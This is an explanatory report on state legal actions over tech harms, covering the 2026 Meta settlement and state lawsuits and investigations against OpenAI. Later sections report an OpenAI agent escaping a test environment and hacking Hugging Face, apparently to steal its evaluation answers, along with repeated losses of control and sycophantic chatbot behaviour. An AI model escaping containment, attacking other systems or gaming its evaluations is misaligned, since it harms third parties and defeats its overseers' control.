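By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general ban on state AI laws. The House approved a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it from the bill. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defense bill failed later that year. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal statute to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

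These federal efforts haven't removed the laws that the coalition would probably use. The moratorium targeted rules written for AI, and a compromise version in the Senate expressly exempted general laws on unfair or deceptive practices, as long as they didn't place an undue burden on AI. Trump's order also told officials that their proposal for a federal statute should not override state child-safety protections. A state law written specifically for chatbots is therefore more vulnerable to federal preemption than New York's section 349, which isn't specific to AI.

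Congress could still write a broader law that, like the airline law in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines*, blocks even general consumer-protection statutes. A ban on state laws "relating to" AI models might stop a state from challenging ChatGPT's design as unfair. Using the ban to protect false advertising or broken privacy promises would be much harder to justify, because those are illegal whether or not a company uses AI.

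## How a multistate settlement is made: the Meta agreement of 2026

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram harm young people. The deal, which took nearly five years, is probably the best guide to what the OpenAI coalition could obtain, because it also grew out of a joint investigation and mostly concerned how a product's design affects its users.

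### The forms a settlement can take

A company that settles before anyone sues often signs an assurance of discontinuance (some states call it an assurance of voluntary compliance), which is a written promise to an attorney general to stop a practice. The company rarely admits to breaking the law. If it breaks the promise, the attorney general generally has to sue, but the assurance makes the case easier to win. In New York, section 63(15) of the Executive Law treats a breach as initial proof that the company violated the underlying statute. If, for example, OpenAI promised Letitia James that it would stop advertising ChatGPT as safe for young teenagers and then carried on, James would only have to prove that the advertisements ran, and OpenAI would have to show why they weren't deceptive.

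A consent judgment gives the state more power. The attorney general files a complaint, often on the same day as the agreed terms, and a judge signs those terms as a court order. If the company disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt without deciding whether its original conduct was illegal. Some states add a penalty. Under its unfair-competition law, California can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, more than twice the maximum for an ordinary violation of that law.

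The two sides can also sign an ordinary contract. If the company breaks it, the state has to sue, and courts usually award only what the other party lost. If OpenAI skipped a safety test, a state would struggle to show what it had lost. California's 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI is closest to this kind of agreement, though it concerned the company's reorganization and not an alleged violation.

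Meta's settlement agreement with the states is part of the consent judgment, according to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which both sides filed, so breaching the agreement also violates a court order.

Meta, then called Facebook, settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2012 without paying a fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion over accusations that it had violated that settlement.

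### Google's location settlement

States can reach a large settlement without suing together first. In November 2022 Google agreed to pay $391.5 million to 40 states over how it tracked people's locations. Oregon and Nebraska led the investigation, which began after the Associated Press reported in 2018 that Google kept recording the movements of people who had turned off a setting called Location History. A second setting, Web & App Activity, also collected locations and was on by default.

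The states called this deceptive. Google agreed to show users more information whenever they changed a location setting, to stop hiding the important details, and to publish a page explaining what it collected. These terms mostly changed what Google told people, and it could still collect locations from anyone who left the settings on.

Arizona sued Google alone in 2020 and settled for $85 million, more than a fifth of what 40 states shared in their settlement a month later. Texas also sued separately and settled in 2025 for $1.375 billion, in a deal that covered location tracking and two other privacy disputes. A state with the staff to sue alone may therefore do much better than one that joins a group, though most of the 40 probably would not have sued on their own.

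### From investigation to judgment

Eight states led the Meta investigation, which they announced in November 2021 after newspaper reports that year that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. The states were California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*).

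Thirty-three states sued Meta together in federal court in California on 24 October 2023. According to the South Dakota Attorney General's announcement, seven others and the District of Columbia sued in their own courts, and Florida filed a separate federal case. Half of the eight lead states (Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont) were therefore outside the main lawsuit. The OpenAI coalition could split in the same way when its investigation ends, and its leaders could be among the states that act separately.

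The two sides negotiated for more than two years, so the talks must have begun within ten months of the lawsuit. They settled only after the case had become much riskier for Meta. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the states' claims before trial, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. She also ruled that if the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applied, Meta had not met its parental-consent requirements. That federal law covers data from children under 13.

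The trial began in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried their consumer-protection claims, while 29 states pursued the federal privacy claims. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*, reported that the judge planned to use an eight-member advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind her. Testing four states' claims first would have given the other plaintiffs an idea of what their own claims were worth.

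Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified in the first week, and the lawyers expected to call Mark Zuckerberg. The parties filed their settlement on 26 August, before Zuckerberg appeared. Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing the same day, questioned the lawyers about the details and approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Many of that day's articles describe the settlement as awaiting approval, but she had approved it by the evening.

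A judge reviewing a consent judgment asks whether it is "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law. The judge does not decide whether the states could have obtained more. In their motion, the parties argued that experienced lawyers had negotiated hard over a case they knew well. They also had to show that the terms fell within the general scope of the lawsuit. Judges seldom reject a deal that both sides want, and here the states represented the public as well as themselves.

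### The money

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16.7 billion | The most Meta would pay over the claims in the Oakland lawsuit |
| $459 million | Other privacy claims, over Meta's sharing of Facebook users' information |
| $75 million | Legal fees |
| $17.1 billion | The usual figure for the main agreement, roughly the first two amounts together |
| $12.19 billion | The part of the main agreement that Meta must pay whatever its rivals do |
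| About $18 billion | The main agreement plus Texas's separate deal |

Most of these figures come from Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The Wisconsin Department of Justice explained where the separate privacy payment came from.

The largest difference between headline figures comes from whether they include Texas, which negotiated its own agreement worth about $1 billion. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) treats the two as separate deals that together could cost Meta about $18 billion. Some differences come from rounding or from applying percentages to different totals. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) put the guaranteed share at 70%, or about $12.7 billion, and Ortutay and colleagues put the rest at $5.3 billion. These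 add up to $18 billion, so both reports apparently applied the 70–30 split to a total that included Texas.

California's attorney general announced that the state's share would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, while Reuters listed it as $2.2 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* gives the exact maximum as $2,197,944,372.61, so Reuters rounded it up and the attorney general's office seems to have truncated it to $2.1 billion.

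Meta had to make its first guaranteed payment by 26 September 2026 and then owes one every January. Spreading the payments over ten years reduces their cost to Meta, since at 5% interest, ten equal payments totaling $12.19 billion are worth about $10 billion today. Each year's payment, about $1.2 billion, is roughly two days of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The agreement also requires the states to report at least half of the money to the tax authorities as restitution and remediation. US companies generally can't deduct fines, but they can deduct restitution. If Meta deducted half of the guaranteed amount, it would save about $1.3 billion at the federal rate of 21%, and other taxpayers would in effect bear that cost. A coalition negotiating with OpenAI would have to decide whether a larger announced settlement was worth a concession like this.

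The shares are not proportional to population. Colorado, which went to trial, will get up to $615 million, while Ohio, with about twice as many people, will get up to $457 million. Kentucky, which helped lead the case, could receive $513 million. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced $117 million for Alabama, which has slightly more people than Kentucky but is not listed among the states that sued in October 2023. If OpenAI settles on similar terms, the offices that read the documents and prepare for trial could receive several times as much per resident as those that join only at the settlement.

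Meta will pay the remaining 30% only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and together pay the states as much as that share, according to Ortutay and colleagues. Reuters reports that Snap, which owns Snapchat, would also have to adopt the protections, but that only the larger platforms would have to pay.

This arrangement gives the states an extra incentive, worth about $5 billion, to pursue Meta's competitors. It also suits Meta, because Meta argued that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". Julie Scelfo, founder of the campaign group Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the appeal to rivals was "all about market share".

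### Counting the states

Depending on the report, Meta settled with 27, 29, 47 or 48 states, or with 51 or 52 attorneys general. Nearly all of these figures are accurate, but they measure different things.

Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, counted the 29 states that were still plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit, the same 29 listed in the joint motion. Georgia, Michigan, Missouri and North Dakota had sued with them in 2023 and were no longer plaintiffs, but all four joined the settlement. Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) counted everyone in the main agreement, which covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, or 51 attorneys general. Adding Texas gives 48 states and 52 attorneys general. The count of 27 in MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms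 gets judge's approval* (2026) is the only one with no obvious explanation, and it may be a mistake.

### What Meta has to do

The fullest official list of the terms is the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). For users under 18, the main ones are:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
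- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- hidden counts of likes and reactions
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- an optional feed that Meta's algorithm doesn't personalize
- a faster way to report harmful content, with a reply to 90% of reports within six hours

Meta must also get better at detecting users under 18 and removing children under 13, and it must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the nighttime block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

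A court might not have ordered some of these terms. Judge Biedscheid refused to restrict autoplay in New Mexico, but the national settlement lets parents turn it off for their children, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). States accept less money in a settlement than they might win at trial partly because a company can agree to limits that a judge would hesitate to impose.

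EPIC, a privacy group, nevertheless thought that most of the terms repeated state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer. Making a company keep a voluntary promise still has some value, because Meta can no longer quietly drop a parental control that drives users away. But EPIC seems right in its larger criticism that the agreement lets Meta go on using data about people's behavior to keep them on the app, and that teenagers have to ask for the non-personalized feed.

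Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, objected that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". Others feared it would go too far. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gioino that checking ages would intrude on the privacy of all users, since a company can't identify minors without also checking adults.

### The auditor, and what happens if Meta breaks the deal

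An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, while most of the obligations last ten. The auditor can see relevant data, systems and records that aren't legally privileged, and can talk to Meta's staff. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publishes summaries, according to JURIST. For the remaining five years, the states will apparently have to rely more on their own investigators, user complaints and whatever reports Meta still owes them.

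Some terms are much easier to audit than others. Anyone can open a test account for a 15-year-old and see whether the app locks at midnight. Counting replies sent within six hours requires access to Meta's records but little judgment. The parties could disagree for years about whether the company has done enough to "improve" its safety measures, because that is a matter of opinion.

If Meta breaks a term, the states can go back to the court that entered the judgment. The 29 federal plaintiffs would go to Gonzalez Rogers. The other 22 attorneys general need separate consent judgments, and none gets its first guaranteed payment until a court enters its judgment. Meta could face enforcement in many courts at once, and judges could interpret the same term differently.

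Parents can't enforce the settlement, because it gives private people no right to sue over a breach. A mother who finds that the nighttime block doesn't work can complain to her attorney general, but she may not get a response. The courts can modify the terms, which matters because, over ten years, teenagers may move to products that the agreement doesn't mention.

Few of the changes have taken effect. Meta has four months from the start of the agreement to introduce the non-personalized feed, six months for most other terms and a year for the main age checks. The first of those deadlines falls in late December 2026, so nobody can judge yet whether Meta is complying.

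In exchange, the states gave up the consumer-protection and children's privacy claims in their lawsuits, along with some other claims. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

### New Mexico and Florida

New Mexico had little reason to join. Its two-stage trial had already produced a $942 million judgment over child safety, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. That is about $440 per resident, compared with a maximum of about $56 per resident for California.

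New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that he had hoped a national deal would match the protections he had won. He objected mainly that the agreement would give children in other states less protection than those in New Mexico. It did not ban romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, and he wanted stronger protection from adults who target children in private messages. But he also called the agreement historic and "real progress".

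Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was harsher, calling the payments "peanuts" compared with the harm Meta had done. Meta had estimated that losing at trial could cost it up to $1.4 trillion, and $17.1 billion is about 1.2% of that. Florida had helped lead the original investigation, so Uthmeier's office presumably knew the evidence.

The states that signed responded mainly that the deal would make children safer sooner. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised real protections "right now, no more waiting", and his Alabama counterpart, Steve Marshall, called the deal a "monumental victory". Calvert (2026) noted in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that both sides give something up in a settlement and that the result seldom satisfies campaign groups.

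Bonta's argument is better than it may sound. No judge would have awarded anything close to $1.4 trillion, since courts reduce penalties of that kind or strike them down as excessive. A win in Oakland would also have led to appeals, during which Meta could have asked to keep its design unchanged. New Mexico's order may be tougher, but it covers one small state and lasts only five years. The signing states' case is weakest on the amount, because a company that can pay an installment with two days' revenue may treat the settlement as a business expense.

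### Terms for a chatbot

Few precedents involve AI companies themselves. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender that uses AI but doesn't sell it, partly over the risk that its AI models treated some applicants unfairly. The example closest to a claim about ChatGPT is Texas's September 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. Texas accused Pieces of exaggerating the software's accuracy, including by advertising that it produced a severe error less than once in 100,000 cases. Pieces paid nothing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

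California and Delaware obtained more from OpenAI during its 2025 reorganization, but they did so through their authority over charities, which the rest of the coalition lacks.

The table below is inference. Neither OpenAI nor the states have published any proposed terms.

| Term in the Meta deal | Possible version for ChatGPT | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit and nighttime block | Limits on companion-style or emotional conversations for minors | A teenager may be doing homework, or may need help at 2 a.m. |
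| Age checks | Age prediction with a maximum error rate | Catching more children means misjudging more adults |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters | No romantic role play with minors | Software has to recognize it in millions of different conversations |
| Reply to 90% of reports in six hours | Refer a set share of users in crisis to human help | Someone has to decide what counts as a crisis |
| Non-personalized feed | An option to turn off memory and choose a plainer tone | Few people may use it |
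| No misleading safety claims | The same | Few, since the law already forbids them |
| Independent auditor | The same, with access to models and test results | Few auditors know how to test language models |

A test for sycophancy would be the term with no counterpart in the Meta deal. A settlement could require OpenAI to run the test before each release, give the auditor the results and delay any model that scored worse than the one it replaced. OpenAI has already promised to run such tests, so it would have trouble arguing that they are unworkable, but it might object strongly to letting an auditor block a release.

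Béjar's complaint would apply here too. If OpenAI wrote the test, it could train a model to pass without making the model much more honest. An auditor could guard against this by writing some of the questions and keeping them secret. The auditor would also need to test long conversations, in which OpenAI's safeguards can weaken.

Ten years is a long time for such terms, and a rule that named GPT-4o would already be nearly useless. The states would do better to set goals that apply to any model, such as a limit on how often it may encourage a user who describes a delusion, and let the court update the measurement method. OpenAI's lawyers would probably want precise instructions instead, because a company can more easily prove that it followed instructions than that it achieved a goal.

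The states might also get more by asking for terms that would do little harm to OpenAI's business. Notifying parents, publishing test results and keeping health conversations out of advertising would cost OpenAI some money and drive away some users. A time limit would directly reduce how much people use the product, so OpenAI would likely fight it harder.

### Competitors, private lawsuits and other states

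A settlement binds only those who sign it. If OpenAI agreed to make ChatGPT less flattering, Google, Anthropic and xAI could leave their chatbots unchanged, and people who liked flattery could switch. OpenAI might therefore ask for a condition like Meta's, with part of the payment depending on what its rivals do. Even if the states agreed, they would still have to persuade or sue each rival separately.

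A settlement would not end the private lawsuits either. Meta and other social media companies still face more than 3,000 claims from individuals and families and about 1,300 from school districts, according to Insurance Journal. The Meta agreement expressly does not affect such claims. If OpenAI settled with the states, the families suing it could continue their cases, and any internal documents that became public along the way might help them. OpenAI would probably insist on denying liability so that families couldn't present the settlement as an admission.

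States that stay out also keep their claims. OpenAI would want Florida and the eight states that sued it in October to join any deal, since paying dozens of states would be less attractive if the most determined ones kept suing. States that are already suing can still join a settlement late, as Tennessee did in the Meta case. It signed even though its own trial against Meta in Nashville was nearly over when the agreement was announced. Tennessee's share could reach $739 million, more than Pennsylvania's, although Pennsylvania has nearly twice as many people. The trial probably strengthened Tennessee's position in the talks.

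### How the stock offering affects the talks

OpenAI's planned public offering gives the company a reason to settle sooner. Investors can estimate the effect of a known payment, especially one spread over ten years, much more easily than the effect of an investigation that might end in a small fine, a penalty in the billions or an order to redesign ChatGPT.

Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day it announced the largest payment of its kind. This is weak evidence that investors didn't think the settlement was worse than continuing the trial, since many things move a share price. OpenAI's bankers could make the same point to its board.

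The states know this and could ask for more while the offering is pending. James can also apply pressure through the Martin Act, a New York law that lets the attorney general pursue securities fraud without proving intent to deceive. If OpenAI told investors that its safeguards worked well while its own tests showed otherwise, she could treat that as a separate violation. The company would therefore have to be as careful about safety claims in its prospectus as in its advertisements.

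The offering could also make a deal harder. Investors would be paying largely for OpenAI's growth, so terms that reduced how long people used ChatGPT might lower the share price more than a payment of several billion dollars would. OpenAI might offer the states a large payment to avoid such terms. The attorneys general would then have to choose between money that looks impressive when announced and changes that might protect more people.

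OpenAI could also disclose the investigation as a risk and sell its shares anyway, as companies under investigation often do. The states have had less than six months with whatever records OpenAI has produced, while the Meta investigation ran for almost two years before anyone sued. They may not know enough yet to say what a fair settlement would be. They can wait if the company is in more of a hurry than they are, but much of the pressure from the offering will disappear once the shares are sold.

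## When states sue instead of waiting for the group

By early December 2026, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI without waiting for the joint inquiry to finish. Florida sued first, on 1 June. Eight more sued on 14 October, Texas sued the same month, and California followed on 16 November. New York and Colorado, the two states most reliably linked to the inquiry, have not announced lawsuits.

### Waiting or suing

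A state that stays in a joint investigation can use other offices' lawyers and evidence and collect a share of any settlement. But it moves more slowly than it could alone, and it gives up control to the lead states. The Meta investigation took nearly five years to produce a settlement.

A state that sues alone chooses its own claims, court and remedies. The judge can set a trial date, which often prompts the company to offer a settlement. The state also keeps whatever it wins, which benefited Arizona in its case against Google and, so far, has benefited New Mexico in its case against Meta.

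A state that sues alone has to prove the whole case itself. In an investigation, only the state gets to ask questions, but once Florida sued, OpenAI could demand Florida's records too. It might ask, for example, whether state agencies and schools were using ChatGPT while the attorney general was calling it dangerous. Suing early also risks losing for lack of evidence, and a state that loses normally can't bring the same claims again.

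Outside law firms can reduce the financial risk of suing alone. Bloomberg Law noted that the firm representing Kentucky in its suit against a chatbot company had played a leading role in the opioid and social media cases. Such firms often work for a share of any money recovered, so even a small attorney general's office can sue a company of OpenAI's size. But a firm paid this way may prefer a large payment over changes that would make the product safer.

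The group loses a state's lawyers when that state leaves, but a state that stays and wants different terms from the other members can hold up the negotiations.

### Florida's lawsuit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed his suit in Highlands County, a mostly rural county of about 100,000 people, rather than in the state capital. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) justifies the choice by alleging that thousands of people there use ChatGPT. The defendants are Sam Altman and five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit foundation.

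Florida's consumer-protection law can make executives personally liable for deceptive practices they directed or knowingly permitted, according to theinnovationattorney. Uthmeier's lawyers therefore allege that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production and that he personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

The complaint has ten counts:

- four under the consumer-protection law, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting young children's data
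- negligence and gross negligence
- two product-liability claims, for a defective design and for failing to warn users
- fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI but not Altman
- public nuisance

The product-liability claims treat ChatGPT like a faulty power tool, so OpenAI could be liable even if it had been careful. Florida argues that ordinary people don't expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could have built one without the harmful features. It also argues that the dangers outweigh the benefits, citing OpenAI's own statement that AI could cause human extinction. This argument is weak, since a warning about future AI is little evidence that the ChatGPT on sale today is defective. Unlike the deception claim, the product-liability claims also require proof that ChatGPT caused people's injuries.

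The children's data claim uses standards from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to notify parents and get verifiable consent before collecting a young child's data. If a service isn't aimed at children, this requirement applies only when the company actually knows it is dealing with a child. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows young children use ChatGPT and that they can open an account by entering a false date of birth. OpenAI could reply that even if it knows some users lie about their age, it doesn't know which ones.

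Florida wants up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes violations that OpenAI should have known about. Uthmeier's lawyers say tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida also seeks triple and punitive damages, its legal costs, a ban on misleading safety claims, and an order against collecting young children's data without notice and parental consent. It has asked for a jury trial.

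Most of the evidence in the complaint comes from OpenAI's advertisements, blog and social media posts, along with interviews and news reports. Uthmeier sued so soon after announcing his investigation that his lawyers had little time to obtain internal records. They may now get those records through the lawsuit, but only after making their accusations.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, where the judge would not have to stand for election in Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* described this in August as a fight to keep the case from a state jury. A company sued by a state can usually move the case to federal court only if it depends on federal law. Uthmeier's lawyers had prepared for this by disclaiming any federal claim in the complaint and writing that they cited federal statutes only to show what public policy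 requires.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The children's data claim was probably OpenAI's best argument for federal court, because it relies heavily on a federal statute. Companies usually can't appeal an order like this. No public ruling has addressed whether OpenAI broke Florida law.

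The decision should help other states that want to stay in their own courts, although judges elsewhere don't have to follow it. OpenAI normally had 30 days after receiving each of the October complaints to try to move the case to federal court, and nothing public shows whether it did.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's criminal investigation is separate from the lawsuit, though Harvey reported that the lawsuit grew out of it. According to The Next Web, the suspect in the Florida State University shooting asked for advice on weapons, ammunition, timing and campus locations in the chat logs that prompted the investigation. The lawsuit covers much more, including unreliable answers, compulsive use and children's data.

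To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would probably have to prove much more about what people at the company knew or intended than the lawsuit requires. That would be difficult unless OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations, or its staff had noticed them, before the shooting. Florida has announced no charges against the company.

The lawsuit and the criminal investigation could interfere with each other. An employee who fears prosecution can refuse to testify in the lawsuit, and OpenAI could ask the judge to pause the lawsuit until the criminal investigation ends.

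### The August letter

In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test and spent days hacking Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to its own evaluation. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to Altman about the break-in. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the coalition, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

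In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop prompting models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run such tests safely. The letter has no legal force of its own, so OpenAI could keep testing without disobeying an order. But the demand to stop these tests went well beyond consumer protection, and some of the same states later asked courts to restrict OpenAI's research.

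The signatories were Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General listed Alaska instead of Arkansas, probably by mistake, since the signature on the letter is that of Arkansas's Tim Griffin.)

Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed this letter, all but Arizona and West Virginia. Florida and Texas, which have also sued, signed it too, so eight of the 15 signatories have now sued OpenAI, and Alabama has issued a subpoena.

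| State | Sued in 2026 | Court | Signed the December 2025 letter | Signed the August 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Highlands County | Yes | Yes |
| Arizona | 14 October | Maricopa County | No | No |
| Arkansas | 14 October | Faulkner County | Yes | Yes |
| Idaho | 14 October | Ada County | Yes | Yes |
| Iowa | 14 October | Polk County | Yes | Yes |
| Kansas | 14 October | Shawnee County | No | Yes |
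| Montana | 14 October | Lewis and Clark County | Yes | Yes |
| Nebraska | 14 October | Buffalo County | No | Yes |
| West Virginia | 14 October | Mason County | Yes | No |
| Texas | October | A state court | No | Yes |
| California | 16 November | San Francisco | No | No |

Two in five signatories of the August letter sued on 14 October, compared with about one in eight of the states that signed the December letter. The group behind the October suits may have formed, at least partly, around the Hugging Face break-in.

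### Eight lawsuits on one day

The October suits are a compromise between joint and separate action. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. But each state sued under its own law in its own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the effort bipartisan, though only one of the eight attorneys general, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat, and the other seven are Republicans.

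Suing this way lets the states split the cost of preparing a case while keeping local judges and juries. Five of the eight sued in their capital's county. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia chose smaller counties elsewhere, as Florida had done. A state may prefer such a county because of its jurors or its court's lighter caseload.

Kansas can carry on even if OpenAI defeats Iowa, because Kansas was not part of that case. But if OpenAI loses to Iowa, other states may be able to use the loss, since many courts stop a company from disputing a fact it has already contested and lost. The shared text is also a risk for the states, because if one judge finds a basic flaw in it, OpenAI will cite that ruling against the other seven.

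The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe and reliable when it wasn't. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the alleged harms include ChatGPT encouraging violence, suicide and paranoia, and giving dangerous medical advice and even poor tax advice. The states also say OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent on the chatbot.

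The states argue that OpenAI only appeared to care about safety. As evidence, they cite its largely abandoned nonprofit status, its unkept promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The broken promise may be the most useful of these in court because OpenAI should have records of how much computing power its safety teams received. A court would still have to decide whether ordinary customers cared about that promise when they chose a chatbot.

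The complaints differ. Montana also sued under its privacy law, and Iowa added a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

OpenAI answered that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers and that it would keep improving them. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures suggest that most teenagers use it harmlessly, but they don't resolve the states' main concern, because the average can be low even if a small number of teenagers talk to the chatbot for hours, and someone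 who uses it for homework can also confide in it at night.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". But an attorney general can't write rules for an industry, only sue companies that appear to have broken the law.

### The demand about self-improving models

The states want penalties, damages, the deletion of some data and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are safe, Stanciuc reported, citing Reuters. Xinhua reported that only some of the suits make this demand, and that OpenAI would have to show the models are aligned with human values. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

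This order would be very unusual in a consumer-protection case. Judges normally match an injunction to the violation, so if OpenAI had lied about ChatGPT's safety, a judge would usually order it to stop lying. The public nuisance claim gives the states a better basis, because a court can order someone to end a danger to the public even if nobody has bought anything. The states could cite the Hugging Face break-in as proof that OpenAI's experiments are dangerous, but they would still have to connect that break-in, which happened during a hacking test, to research on self-improvement.

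A judge would also have to define self-improvement. Engineers already use AI to write code for new models, so a broad ban could cover much of what every AI company does. There is no agreed test for whether a model shares human values. A county judge in West Virginia would probably hesitate to halt research in San Francisco. The states may expect to trade this demand for something more modest, such as outside inspections of OpenAI's tests.

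### Texas and California

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The case closely resembles Florida's.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its main business for unfair competition and public nuisance.

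The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying that it tested its models in secure environments and watched them closely. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days before OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. They also say OpenAI admitted to them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) described these incidents as escapes from containment, though not every escape necessarily led to an attack on another company.

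OpenAI's monitoring may not have been unusual. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or restrain them with prompts (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI could use the comparison to argue that it wasn't reckless, though a common practice can still be unsafe.

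California also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is California's account, but it is the most detailed public one of how OpenAI has responded to a state's subpoena. It fits poorly with the company's promise in June to engage constructively. OpenAI may be more forthcoming with New York, since records of a break-in could expose it to claims from every organization its agents entered.

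By suing instead of asking a court to enforce his subpoenas, Bonta can also seek penalties and an order to make the tests safer.

### What the lawsuits mean for the New York-led inquiry

None of the 11 states is a confirmed member of the coalition. The evidence is strongest for California, which ConsumerAffairs and Business Insider named as a leader, though neither gave a source. If they were right, one of the inquiry's leaders sued on its own five months after the June subpoena. California could still belong to the group, because its lawsuit concerns agents and security, while the subpoena reportedly concerns ChatGPT's users.

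Five of the 12 states that didn't sign the December letter have sued, compared with six of the 38 that did. This is consistent with many signatories waiting for the joint inquiry, but the numbers are small. Texas and California have large offices and often sue technology companies anyway.

Florida can't have relied on documents from the June subpoena, because it sued 11 days before James served that subpoena. California cites the answers to its own subpoenas. It is harder to tell whether the October states used New York's records. The allegations that Bernard and Hendrix describe rest largely on OpenAI's public claims, its admissions about the break-in, and whistleblowers, all of which the states could have found without New York's help. One of those states may still have used New York's records to decide what to look for, but no state has said so.

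The separate suits don't limit James's powers, and they could help her. Documents and testimony often become public before or during a trial, which would let her use them without negotiating for them. Judges will also start to decide legal questions that no state has yet tested against OpenAI, such as whether ChatGPT counts as a product. New York and the other remaining states can adjust their own claims based on the results at little cost.

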